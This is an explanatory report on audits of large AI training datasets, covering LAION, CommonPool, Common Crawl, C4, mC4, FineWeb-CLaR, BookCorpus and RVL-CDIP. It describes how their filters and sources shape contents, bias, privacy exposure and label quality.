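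As with Tiny Images, other people still had copies. LAION urged anyone with the old version to compare the two and delete anything missing from the new one. The new version also leaves out tens of millions of other pairs, so the comparison does not reveal which links were illegal. Thiel commended the cleanup, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, but also wanted developers to withdraw models trained on the old data. That week Runway ML took down an early version of Stable Diffusion. These removals do not show how much a few thousand images among billions affect a model.

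In June 2026, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* still described LAION's datasets as the most common data for researchers replicating CLIP, and it named the two original releases instead of the cleaned one. LAION has also extended its approach to other media. Its *News & releases* announces a web-scale collection of captioned sound recordings and a collection of 13 million hours of video. One person would need nearly 1,500 years to watch all the video without a break, so any audit will have to rely on samples and software.

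### What the CLIP filter leaves out

The audits of LAION examined what passed its CLIP filter, but Rachel Hong and three colleagues studied what CLIP filtering removes. They used DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image and caption pairs that another group had released in April 2023. CommonPool also came from Common Crawl, but its makers did not apply a CLIP filter, so that researchers could compete to find the best filter. Hong and colleagues took a random 12.8 million pairs, applied one of the makers' own filters, which kept the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, and compared how often different kinds of material passed.

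- Captions in English passed 48% of the time, more often than captions in any other common language. The next highest rates were mostly for Western European languages.
- Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website. The lowest rates for individual sites were mostly for those in non-Western countries.
- Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed less often than captions with other words for groups of people.
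- Among pictures with a single face, Amazon's face-analysis software labelled 42% more as male than as female before filtering and 64% more afterwards. The filter removed pictures of older women at especially high rates, but below the age of 20 it favoured girls over boys.

Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for this pattern, in which groups with little material in the raw data lose a larger share of it in filtering than other groups do. The pattern is clearest and easiest to explain for language. OpenAI trained CLIP mostly on English captions, so an accurate caption in Thai may get a low score simply because CLIP handles Thai badly. This finding applies less directly to LAION-5B, because LAION used a multilingual version of CLIP and a lower cut-off for captions in languages other than English.

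The results for groups of people are more mixed. When Hong and colleagues sorted faces by their similarity to photographs of people who had stated their own race, about two thirds fell into the white group. Pictures in the Black group passed the filter most often and those in the Asian group least often, so smaller groups did not always lose a larger share of their pictures. Captions with "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate, probably because they were in English. Captions with another word could therefore pass less often than these and still pass more often than average.

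Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their groups only roughly approximate real ones, and they do not claim that CLIP rejected pictures because of the people in them. Some websites have more carefully written alt-text than others, and any filter that checks captions would remove more pictures of a group that appears mostly on sites with careless alt-text. Whatever the cause, a model trained on the filtered data would learn from fewer pictures of that group.

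LAION and DataComp chose their filters partly by how well the resulting models did on tests such as ImageNet. Whether a picture enters a new dataset therefore depends indirectly on whether pictures like it help a model recognize ImageNet's categories, which were not chosen to represent the web.

CommonPool's makers had already filtered it for sexual material, but Hong and colleagues still found 211 sexually explicit captions among about 400,000 pairs whose websites they could classify. That suggests the whole dataset contains between 6.3 and 7.2 million. Only 11 of the 211, or about 5%, passed the CLIP filter, compared with 30% of captions in general. The filter therefore removed most of the explicit captions, although nobody designed it for that purpose. The 5% is a rough figure because it is based on so few cases.

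### Passports and résumés

Rachel Hong returned to CommonPool with a different team, which included legal scholars, to look for personal information. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025), they downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset in April 2025, searched the captions and the text visible in the pictures for signs of private documents, and checked the results by eye. They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, US social security numbers and passports, including a child's. They also found a photograph of a child unconscious in hospital, with a caption that gave the child's full name and medical condition.

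The researchers made their most careful estimate for résumés. A keyword search returned 3,634 downloadable pictures, of which 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not an obvious fake. They looked for each person online and confirmed 168 of the documents, counting one only if a public profile or news story with the same name matched it on at least three details, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. Scaling up from the 168 and allowing for sampling error, they estimated that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. The true number is probably higher, because a keyword search misses some résumés and not everyone has a public profile. Some of the confirmed documents gave the person's disability, religion or criminal record, and some included details about other people, such as a child's date of birth.

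CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by having their download program blur faces by default, though users can turn this off. In the makers' test, the program's face detector found about 91% of the faces, compared with 94% for Amazon's. Hong and colleagues estimate that the program leaves real faces unblurred in at least 100 million pictures. The makers warned in the dataset's documentation that it was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data and said that they intended it for research, but the licence they chose allows commercial use.

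The usual defence of such collections is that everything in them was already public. European data protection law covers personal data even when it is public, while California's privacy law exempts much of what people have made public themselves. Hong and colleagues argue that the exemption is too broad, because people publish things for particular purposes. Someone who posts a résumé wants employers to read it, and most of the résumés the team could date went online before 2022, when few people could have expected an image generator to learn from them. The argument is even stronger for the child in hospital, whose parents may have agreed to a news story but probably not to anything else. It is weaker for celebrities, whose names appear in about 113,000 of the sampled pairs, often in connection with their public work.

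There is also a dispute over who should remove the material. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a member of LAION replied that the website was responsible, since the dataset's curators "are not hosting any of these images". Deleting a link from the dataset does leave the picture online, but deleting the picture from one website may leave copies on others. Of the 168 résumés, 54 came from a Bing address and 53 from Pinterest's image server, where the people they describe may never have put them. A dataset maker can at least stop directing new users to a picture, though this doesn't change copies of the dataset that people already have. People had already downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than two million times.

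## Common Crawl and C4: what web text contains and what filters remove

LAION and CommonPool both started from Common Crawl pages, as do most large text corpora used to train language models. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that powered the first ChatGPT. The contents of such a corpus depend on which pages the crawler fetched and which ones the corpus makers' filters removed.

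### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl is a small California nonprofit. Its founder, Gil Elbaz, left Google in 2007 because he worried that the company's huge store of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation", and he wanted start-ups and individuals to have crawl data too. He did not create the archive to train AI, and for most of its history its users were mainly researchers from various fields.

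Baack adapted the genealogical method of Denton and colleagues. He interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer in mid-2023, for about 40 minutes each, and read its website, slides and mailing list.

Since 2017 the crawler has ranked websites by harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a site from all the others. For a site x it is

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

where the sum runs over every other site y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. If three sites link directly to a birdwatching site and ten more lead to it in two steps, its score is 3 + 10 × ½ = 8. A higher score makes a visit more likely and raises the number of pages the crawler fetches. The software also favours pages that are new or that it has not visited lately. In August 2023 its database listed 25 billion addresses. A monthly crawl stops at about three billion pages,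 because the director expects lower-ranked pages to contain more junk.

Common Crawl's crawl engineer told Baack it is "absolutely not true" that the archive contains the entire web, though people often claim it does. The crawler may miss a site that few others link to, however good the site is. About half the addresses in each crawl have appeared in earlier ones. Facebook has long blocked the crawler, and the New York Times and other publishers now block it too, to keep their work out of AI training. Most of the text is in English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and many multilingual sites show it their English version.

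Common Crawl's staff fight spam but do not otherwise remove pages for their content. The director says that somebody measuring how common hate speech is in a country needs the hateful pages. This policy is sensible for an archive, but it leaves the filtering to AI developers. Some of them use Common Crawl mainly because others do. BigScience, a research collaboration that wanted a more open alternative to the big companies' datasets, included filtered Common Crawl text because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models.

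### How much hate speech the crawl contains

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) took a random 1% of the files from the November/December 2020 crawl. After filtering by language, they had 5,835,339 pages, which they ran through three hate speech detectors. Hate Sonar is a classifier trained on web forums and Twitter, DELIMIT is a neural network trained on social media posts, and the third detector counts terms from Hatebase, a list of hateful words and phrases.

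| Detector | Pages flagged |
|---|---|
| Hate Sonar | 4.02% |
| DELIMIT | 5.24% |
| Hatebase, at least 1 term | 17.78% |
| Hatebase, at least 3 terms | 6.38% |
| Hatebase, at least 10 terms | 1.16% |

The same word list flags either about 68,000 pages in the sample as hateful or just over a million, depending on how many listed terms a page must contain. Luccioni and Viviano chose three because they knew that word lists produce many false positives. That threshold also happens to bring the list's figure close to those of the two classifiers.

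The similar estimates are weak evidence that the true figure is around 5%, because the detectors found different things. The word list caught racial slurs. Hate Sonar also caught debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories, while many of the pages that DELIMIT flagged were pornography describing violence against particular ethnic groups. Luccioni and Viviano looked at samples of the flagged pages but did not report how often each detector was wrong. Classifiers trained on short posts may also do badly on long web pages.

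The figures also aren't comparable with the hate content rate of about 0.3% for LAION's captions. A web page may have thousands of words, compared with a few in a caption, so it has many more chances to contain something a detector will flag.

### How Google's researchers cut C4 from the crawl

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is one of the most widely reused text corpora and the one that critics have documented best. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, made it to train their T5 language model. They explain that most of the text in Common Crawl is not natural language at all. It consists largely of menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish, and much of the rest is of little use for the tasks they had in mind. They took the crawl of April 2019 and applied these rules:

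- Keep a page only if a language detector gives at least a 99% probability that it is in English.
- Keep a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark.
- Drop any line that contains the word "Javascript", since many pages warn visitors to switch it on.
- Discard any page with fewer than five sentences.
- Discard any page with the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket, which usually means computer code.
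- Discard any page that contains any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".
- Where the same three sentences in a row occur more than once, keep one copy.

Most of these rules are crude ways to find prose. The punctuation rule removes navigation menus, but it also removes a recipe's list of ingredients and most lines of a poem. The curly bracket rule removes programming tutorials along with the broken pages it was meant to catch.

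C4's makers justify its cleaning rules on practical grounds. They trained the same model on C4 and on an English version without the rules. The model did worse on all seven of their measures when trained on the uncleaned text, even though that dataset was about eight times as large. But the comparison removed all the rules at once, so it doesn't show whether the list of bad words contributed anything.

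### Where C4's text comes from

Google released a script for recreating C4, but running it cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues put a ready-made copy online, along with two less filtered versions for comparison. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), their paper on the dataset, reports counts of what C4 contains.

Google's patent search contributed more text to C4 than any other website. Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific publishers also ranked high, and US military sites supplied almost 34 million tokens (words and punctuation marks). Google uses machine translation to put foreign patents into English, and more than 10% of the patents in C4 come from offices that require another language. That figure is an upper limit on the machine-translated share, since many of these offices also accept a translation supplied by the applicant. Some older patents were digitized with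 text-recognition software, which adds spelling errors and drops words.

Dodge and colleagues also looked up where 175,000 randomly chosen pages were hosted. Just over half were on servers in the United States. For every 100 US pages, there were 3.4 in India, 0.1 in the Philippines and 0.03 in Nigeria, though all three countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many websites rent servers abroad, so these figures understate how much Indians and Nigerians wrote, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

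C4 also contains benchmark items. Dodge and colleagues searched it for exact copies of test items, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They found 15.49% of the correct summaries for XSum, which asks a model to summarise a news article in a sentence, and 24.88% for the short version of TIFU, another summarising test. A model trained on these summaries can repeat them, so its score on those items may not measure its ability to summarise. In other cases C4 contained the input without the answer. It had 53.6% of the sentences in QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, because those sentences came from Wikipedia.

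Benchmark makers and C4's makers had drawn on the same web pages, and the researchers found no sign that the leaked answers came from people uploading the benchmarks. Their search counted only exact matches, so it would have missed any copy with a changed word.

### How the blocklist discards a harmless page

C4 filters pages with a list of bad words that was created to keep obscenities out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. A mistake that would have hidden one suggestion therefore removes a whole page from the dataset.

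Suppose a budgerigar owner puts up a page with a menu, the heading "Caring for budgies" and eight sentences of advice.

1. The language detector is confident that the page is in English, so it stays.
2. The menu and the heading do not end in punctuation, so those lines go.
3. Eight sentences remain, which is more than the minimum, and there is no code or placeholder text.
4. One sentence reads: "You can tell the sex of an adult budgie by the colour of the skin above its beak." The word "sex" is on the list, so the whole page goes, including the seven sentences about seed, cages and vets.

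The filter would have kept the page if the owner had written "whether an adult budgie is male or female". It would also have kept a page of insults that used no listed word.

The counts from Dodge and colleagues suggest that this happened often. The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but those pages held 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, probably because a long document has more chances to include a listed word. Dodge and colleagues also sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary, and only 31% of the pages were in largely sexual groups. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics.

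### Whose pages the blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues then examined which groups of people the removed pages mentioned. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed, ahead of those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a hand-checked sample of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of the sampled documents, however, were offensive or sexual. A filter that removed only offensive or sexual pages would still have removed pages with these words more often than average, because the words also appear in pornography.

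"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" studied whose writing C4's blocklist removed, using a model that estimates a text's variety of English. The model was trained on 60 million tweets and census data on race for the places they came from. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages the model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned, compared with 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned.

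These percentages may be too high. Some of the words on the list are slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed. If the model treats these words as signs of African American English, the pages it puts in that class will be those that contain listed words. A model trained on tweets may also recognise the dialect only in very informal pages, where swearing is common.

African American English is rare in C4 mainly for reasons other than the blocklist. The dialect model classifies only 0.07% of the remaining pages as African American English. If the blocklist removed 42% of the pages in this class, their share beforehand was still only about 0.11%. Most of the shortage therefore comes from the crawl, the other filtering rules, or the model's failure to recognise the dialect in ordinary web prose.

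*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested C4's blocklist again, along with three other filters, on sentences from a 2024 crawl. The blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. The figures were 61.4% for women, 47.3% for men and 99.3% for Central Americans.

These numbers cover only the sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. The blocklist flagged about three quarters of the flagged sentences about transgender people, not three quarters of all sentences about them. The figure for Central Americans may be less reliable because the study accepted as few as 50 sentences for a region, and a few similar websites could account for a result like that.

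Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter flagged. They agreed with each other 85% of the time. Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the students probably saw more doubtful cases than a random sample would contain. The students also judged single sentences, whereas C4's makers discarded whole pages.

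Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists at all. *GlotCC* (2024) describes a corpus for minority languages that uses a list of 3.5 million adult websites to mark pages, and leaves the decision to remove them to users because the list contains mistakes. This keeps harmless pages available, but also leaves pornography in the corpus for any user who doesn't remove the marked pages.

### Corpora in the wrong language

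Google's researchers later made mC4, a version of C4 in 101 languages. They had to drop C4's punctuation rule because, as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes, it depends on English punctuation marks. The makers of such a corpus cannot read most of its languages, so they rely on language detection software to identify which pages are in Hawaiian, for example.

For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check text from mC4 and four other multilingual corpora. For each language, a volunteer marked each of 100 random lines as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all. In the three corpora that pair sentences with translations, a line counted as correct only if the translation was also right.

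| Corpus | Languages checked | Correct, each language counting equally | Correct, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 51 | 87.2% | 98.7% |
| mC4 | 48 | 72.4% | 92.7% |
| ParaCrawl (translations) | 21 | 76.1% | 83.0% |
| CCAligned (translations) | 65 | 29.3% | 53.5% |
| WikiMatrix (translations) | 20 | 23.7% | 50.6% |

The last two columns differ because the data for large languages is much better than the data for small ones. If a corpus has 99 correct lines of English and one line labelled Lingala that is actually in French, it is 99% correct averaged over lines and 50% correct averaged over languages. Eight languages with near-perfect text make up more than 63% of mC4, and developers had mostly tested these corpora on large languages, which helps to explain why few people had noticed the errors.

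In 87 of the 205 samples, less than half the text was usable, and 15 had no correct lines. Much of the text mC4 labeled as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, was Kinyarwanda, from Rwanda, and much of its Hawaiian was Twi, from Ghana. Errors like these arise when the language detector was not trained on a language and assigns its text to one that looks similar.

The volunteers deliberately checked the smallest languages, so the averages do not describe the corpora as a whole. Some used dictionaries to check languages they could not speak, but non-speakers still mostly agreed with proficient speakers. Their labels matched 98% of the time in a comparison on OSCAR, but 79% of the time on CCAligned, even when they only had to say whether a pair was correct. Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that a quick look at 100 lines can reveal a serious problem, which makes it harder to excuse releasing a corpus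 with no usable text.

Kreutzer and colleagues call one of the dangers "representation washing". A corpus that lists 100 languages looks like progress for speakers of all of them, so researchers may put their effort elsewhere. Better language detection is only a partial remedy. When Kreutzer and colleagues applied a stronger detector to the poor-quality parts of CCAligned, the median share of lines in the right languages rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but the filter also removed 77.5% of the good lines, a serious loss for languages with little text online.

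### How a quality filter works

C4 filters text with rules based on particular words and characters. Other developers train classifiers to score each page for quality, many of them modeled on GPT-3's filter. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description.

1. They collected examples of good text: 80 million words each from Wikipedia, from a collection of e-books called Books3, and from OpenWebText, which consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times.
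2. For contrast, they took 240 million words at random from Common Crawl.
3. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart. It gives every word or short phrase i a weight wᵢ, which is positive if the phrase is more typical of the good text. If xᵢ measures how often the phrase occurs on a page and b is a constant, then the page's score is P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ)). A page whose weights add up to 2, including the constant, scores 0.88, and one with a total of −2 scores 0.12.
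4. The developer scores every page in the crawl and keeps mainly the high ones. OpenAI sampled pages with odds that depended on the score, while the makers of the RedPajama corpus kept everything above 0.25.

The classifier's score measures how much a page resembles Wikipedia, published books and what Reddit users liked in the 2010s. Nobody judges the page's quality at any point. The random pages in step 2 include excellent ones, but the classifier still learns to score their style down. The choice of cut-off may also have little to do with quality. Baack quotes the makers of the Pile, another well-known corpus, as using their classifier to "filter our subset of CC to the size we needed".

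Some corpora use a different score, perplexity, which measures how badly a model trained on Wikipedia predicts the words on a page. Luccioni and Viviano used it to divide their pages into thirds. In the most Wikipedia-like third, 0.42% of pages had three or more sexual terms, compared with 3.11% in the least Wikipedia-like third. The gap was much smaller for hate speech, which people can write in complete, well-spelled sentences, and its size depended on the detector. Hate Sonar flagged 3.47% of pages in the most Wikipedia-like third and 5.09% in the least, while the word list flagged 6.19% and 8.26% for having three or more terms. DELIMIT's rates were almost the same, at 5.77% and 5.66%.

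### What the filter made of school newspapers

To find out whose writing such a filter favours, Gururangan and colleagues needed one kind of text from many different places, so they collected 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. The articles came from 1,410 schools whose papers used the same website template. They scored the articles with the rebuilt filter and compared each school's average score with census and education data. For the 968 schools with enough data, they used a regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed.

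Schools scored higher if they were in cities, had more students, or were in places with more college graduates or more expensive homes. Each effect was small. Doubling the value of local homes added one percentage point to the average score, and so did 17 more college graduates per 100 adults. But the effects add up. By the regression's estimates, articles from a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000 would score about 13 points higher than articles from one in a fully rural county where the figures are 15% and $100,000.

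Together, these factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Pieces that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. The filter may therefore disadvantage rural students partly because of what they write about, but it would still reduce their share of a training corpus by about as much.

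One defence of the filter would be that the higher-scoring articles are simply better written. Gururangan and colleagues therefore tried it on texts that people had already judged:

- They found no significant difference in scores between articles from reliable and unreliable news sites.
- For 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign students, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The question mattered far more, and essays about advertising did best by a wide margin.
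- Among books that had won Pulitzer Prizes, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction, and lower than amateur fan fiction as well.

Together these results make a good case that "quality" is the wrong name for the score. They don't show how much rural or personal writing GPT-3's corpus lost, because the study tested a reconstruction of GPT-3's filter and school newspapers are a small and unusual part of the web. Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is unavoidable, but they ask developers to state their criteria and give up the idea of a corpus that suits every purpose.

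### What website owners say about themselves

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied filters on a much larger part of the web in *AboutMe*. They collected "about" pages, where site owners describe themselves, from 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl. They used software to extract each site's topic, the country it mentioned most and, for individuals, roles such as "teacher" or "illustrator". They then ran another random page from each site through ten filters that developers had used, six for assessing quality and four for detecting English.

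The clearest published removal rates are for the rules used to filter training data for DeepMind's Gopher model. These rules remove pages with, for example, too much repetition or too few common English words.

| | Removed least | Removed most |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| Role | Counsellor, 16% | Jewellery designer, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |

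Filtering differs much less by region than by occupation. When Lucy and colleagues read pages from the heavily filtered topics, they found lists of product names and specifications that had probably accompanied pictures. Removing these lists seems reasonable for a text corpus, but it leaves people who communicate through images less represented than counsellors and lawyers, who write in paragraphs.

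The classifiers trained on Wikipedia, books or Reddit links acted partly as topic filters, so a person's line of work affected whether their pages passed. The English detectors treat each page as written in one language, so they could reject English pages from countries where people mix English with other languages.

The study covers only sites with an "about" page, and three quarters of these sites belong to organisations. Lucy and colleagues chose not to guess anyone's race or gender. The study has an advantage over the dialect study of C4 because it uses descriptions written by the site owners themselves.

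### Filters and labels in 2026

Developers still build corpora in broadly the same way. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), they identify the language, remove duplicates and then, in many cases, score pages with a model. Some recent developers filter more lightly. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) introduces a corpus of openly licensed and public domain text, and reports using a quality classifier with an "extremely low threshold" on its web pages to remove only noisy text.

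Some developers have replaced word lists with classifiers trained to detect toxic language. Stranisci and colleagues tested one that comes with Dolma, an open corpus. It flagged 8.1% of the sentences about Central Americans, while the blocklist flagged 99.3%. But it also wrongly flagged a sentence explaining how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, which the blocklist had let through.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced FineWeb, one of the most prominent current corpora, and FineWeb-2 extends it to other languages. Both consist of Common Crawl pages sorted only by language, which does not show whether an Arabic page comes from Egypt or Morocco. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) added labels for region and cultural topic to the two corpora, which together contain 30.9 billion documents.

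They inferred the region from each page's web address, using clues such as a country ending. This labelled 25.6% of the documents. Many of the rest have addresses ending in ".com". The labels are rough. In a sample from the most confident group, only 41.4% matched the region that the page itself declared. There is often no single right answer, since a French company may host a page of Egyptian recipes. Al Ghussin and colleagues warn against treating the labels as facts about authors.

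For culture, they took up to 10,000 documents from each of 5,954 pairings of a language and a region, used software to group them into topics, and assigned each topic to one of 14 categories, such as knowledge, artefacts or kinds of values. These labels are even less reliable. On a test set of 85 topics for which two people had agreed on a category, the final labels matched that category 22.4% of the time. The two people could not settle on a category for another 15 topics.

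The project's firmest results come from counting documents. Al Ghussin and colleagues divided the world into 19 regions and looked for each of the 14 categories in each region. All 266 combinations had at least 50 documents, a very low bar in a corpus of this size, but 56 had no benchmark to test a model on them. An earlier version of the analysis found no coverage of the Caribbean, but this was a sampling error, because that version used only about a fiftieth of the English text. Any audit that relies on a sample can make the same mistake, since samples are most likely to miss small groups.

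A large document count can also be misleading. In 34% of language-region pairs, more than half the documents came from a single website, and in 83 pairs all of them did. These sites were typically multilingual portals or sites that publish machine translations in bulk, so a corpus may have thousands of documents in a small language but almost none that its speakers wrote.

FineWeb-CLaR describes only the pages that FineWeb's filters kept. Finding out whom the filters exclude would require labeling the discarded pages in the same way. Dodge and colleagues could do this for C4 because they had a copy from before the blocklist was applied.

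## BookCorpus and RVL-CDIP: reconstructing where borrowed data came from

BookCorpus contains novels that self-published authors had given away online. RVL-CDIP contains office papers that tobacco companies had to hand over in lawsuits. Nobody wrote these texts to train computers, and the researchers who borrowed them published little about what they contained. Other researchers later documented the contents by examining the files, and they wrote a retrospective datasheet for BookCorpus.

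### What a datasheet asks

In the electronics industry, every component comes with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for datasets, which had no standard documentation. The makers answer questions under seven headings:

- Motivation: why did they make the dataset, and who paid for it?
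- Composition: what is each item, how many are there, and are they a sample of something larger? Are there errors or duplicates? Could a reader identify anyone?
- Collection: how did they get the data, and over what period? Did the people concerned know and agree, and can they change their minds?
- Cleaning and labelling: what did the makers remove or add, and did they keep the raw data?
- Uses: what have people done with the dataset, and what should they not do with it?
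- Distribution: how can others get it, and under what licence?
- Maintenance: who looks after it, and is there a list of known errors?

Datasheets are mainly for people who make or use datasets, but *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that they can also help policymakers and the people whose data is included. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require a datasheet before adding any training dataset to their registries. Datasheets are still voluntary statements by the makers, who can report only the faults they know about.

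### Rebuilding BookCorpus

Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT collected BookCorpus for a program that matched scenes in films to passages in the books they were based on. Their 2015 paper described the dataset in a short paragraph and six statistics. It contained 11,038 free books "written by yet unpublished authors", each more than 20,000 words long. Google later used BookCorpus to train BERT, a language model that went on to process most English searches, and OpenAI used it to train the first GPT. By 2021 the researchers no longer offered the dataset, and on their web page they told visitors to collect their own copy from Smashwords, the e-book site the books came from.

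Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, went through all of the datasheet questions on the makers' behalf. They worked from three sources:

1. The original files were still on the makers' server, and a security hole, which Bandy and Vincent reported, let them download the files.
2. BookCorpusOpen, which a developer named Shawn Presser put together in 2020 by repeating the original procedure, gave them 17,868 newer books for comparison.
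3. They collected the catalogue details of 411,826 books on Smashwords, without the text, to see what BookCorpus was a sample of.

The original files contained 984,846,357 words, exactly the number in the 2015 paper, so Bandy and Vincent probably had the original dataset or something very close to it. They could not confirm that Google and OpenAI had used the same version.

Only 7,185 of the 11,038 books in BookCorpus were distinct. Its makers had sorted the books into 16 genre folders, and a book with several genres could be in more than one folder. As a result, 2,930 books appeared more than once, six of them five times. Ninety-eight files were empty, and 655 fell short of the supposed minimum of 20,000 words. The repetition mattered little for matching books to films, but it matters more for training language models, and C4's makers took care to remove repeated passages.

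Romance made up 26.1% of the files in BookCorpus, compared with 16.0% of the books in the Smashwords catalogue. The real skew is larger because the BookCorpus figure includes duplicate copies. A folder cannot hold two files with the same name, so the 2,880 files in the romance folder are all different books, or about 40% of the corpus's 7,185 distinct books. The gap is partly because the catalogue covers everything on the site, while BookCorpus has little non-fiction. Bandy and Vincent also note that romance sells well in self-publishing. One of the novels is tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female" on Smashwords. People who use a language model trained on that novel, unlike its readers, do not know what they have chosen.

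The findings on religion are weaker because BookCorpus has no information about its books' subjects. Bandy and Vincent counted books about seven belief systems in the Smashwords catalogue and BookCorpusOpen instead. The catalogue had 2,671 books about Christianity and 1,305 about Islam, while BookCorpusOpen had 154 and 229. A sample of free books can therefore reverse the balance of the site it comes from, but these counts don't establish the balance in BookCorpus. A book about a religion may also be hostile to it.

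Many of the books in BookCorpus came with terms restricting how they could be shared. One sentence telling readers who had not bought the book to buy their own copy appeared 788 times, and another barring redistribution "for commercial or non-commercial purposes" appeared 111 times. These counts must include duplicate copies, but they also miss authors who worded their terms differently. Bandy and Vincent conclude that distributing BookCorpus violated the copyright restrictions of many books, but leave the exact nature of the violations to copyright experts. They also matched 2,680 of the books to current Smashwords listings and found that 406 now cost money. Nobody appears to have asked the authors. One told the Guardian in 2016 that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

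Bandy and Vincent estimate that about 3,490 authors contributed to BookCorpus, but they swapped two digits in the number of books, using 7,815 instead of 7,185. With the correct count, their method gives about 3,200 authors.

Bandy and Vincent wrote "unknown" for questions that only the makers could have answered, such as who collected the books, what those people earned, when they did it and whether they kept the raw data. They also added their own questions, including why the authors had written the books. Gebru and colleagues' list covers why someone made a dataset but not why someone made the material in it, a serious gap when the material is borrowed.

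### Five problems from one lawsuit archive

RVL-CDIP has 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, memo, invoice and résumé. Researchers took them in 2015 from an archive of about seven million documents that became public through litigation against American tobacco companies. RVL-CDIP is the standard benchmark for sorting documents by type, and the best reported accuracy on it is 98.8%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, October 2026), an audit of the dataset, traces five problems to where the pages came from.

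The pages contain 2,342 US Social Security numbers. A team of nine searched for sensitive details by hand because automatic detectors were unreliable (Microsoft's missed about 30% of the documents with a Social Security number). They found birth dates, home addresses and other such details on 15,956 pages, 4% of the total. Employers used to identify staff by Social Security number, so the numbers appear on ordinary personnel forms, and nobody removed them before the companies had to disclose their files. Larson and Leach replaced most of these details with invented ones in a matching typeface and blanked out the rest. When they tested a classifier on 445 résumés treated this way, none of its predictions changed, so they argue that researchers have no reason to keep using the originals.

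Checking the labels took much longer, because RVL-CDIP's makers had never defined the categories. Larson and Leach first studied 16,000 pages and wrote criteria for each category. Seven undergraduate volunteers then spent about two years checking all 400,000 pages. They found errors in 10.5% of the labels: 5.2% of pages fitted no category, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted more than one. The labels came with the archive, and library staff had probably assigned them to help people find documents, which does not require sharp boundaries between categories. A program that disagrees with the labels on only 1.2% of pages must be reproducing most of the wrong ones.

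The error rate depends partly on the auditors' criteria. Letters had the highest rate of any category, 31.3%, and about 13 of those percentage points came from the 3,253 letters, out of 25,000, that the volunteers reclassified as memos. Larson and Leach describe the boundary between letters and memos as frequently unclear.

The third problem is that many test pages have a near-copy among the training pages. For each test page, the auditors used CLIP, the model behind LAION's filter, to find the ten most similar training pages, then compared each pair's visual details and text. They found a match for 35.2% of test pages. On 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand, the method made no false matches but missed about one true match in six, so the real figure is probably higher. However, the auditors also counted two copies of the same form with different details filled in as a match, so a stricter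 definition would give a lower figure.

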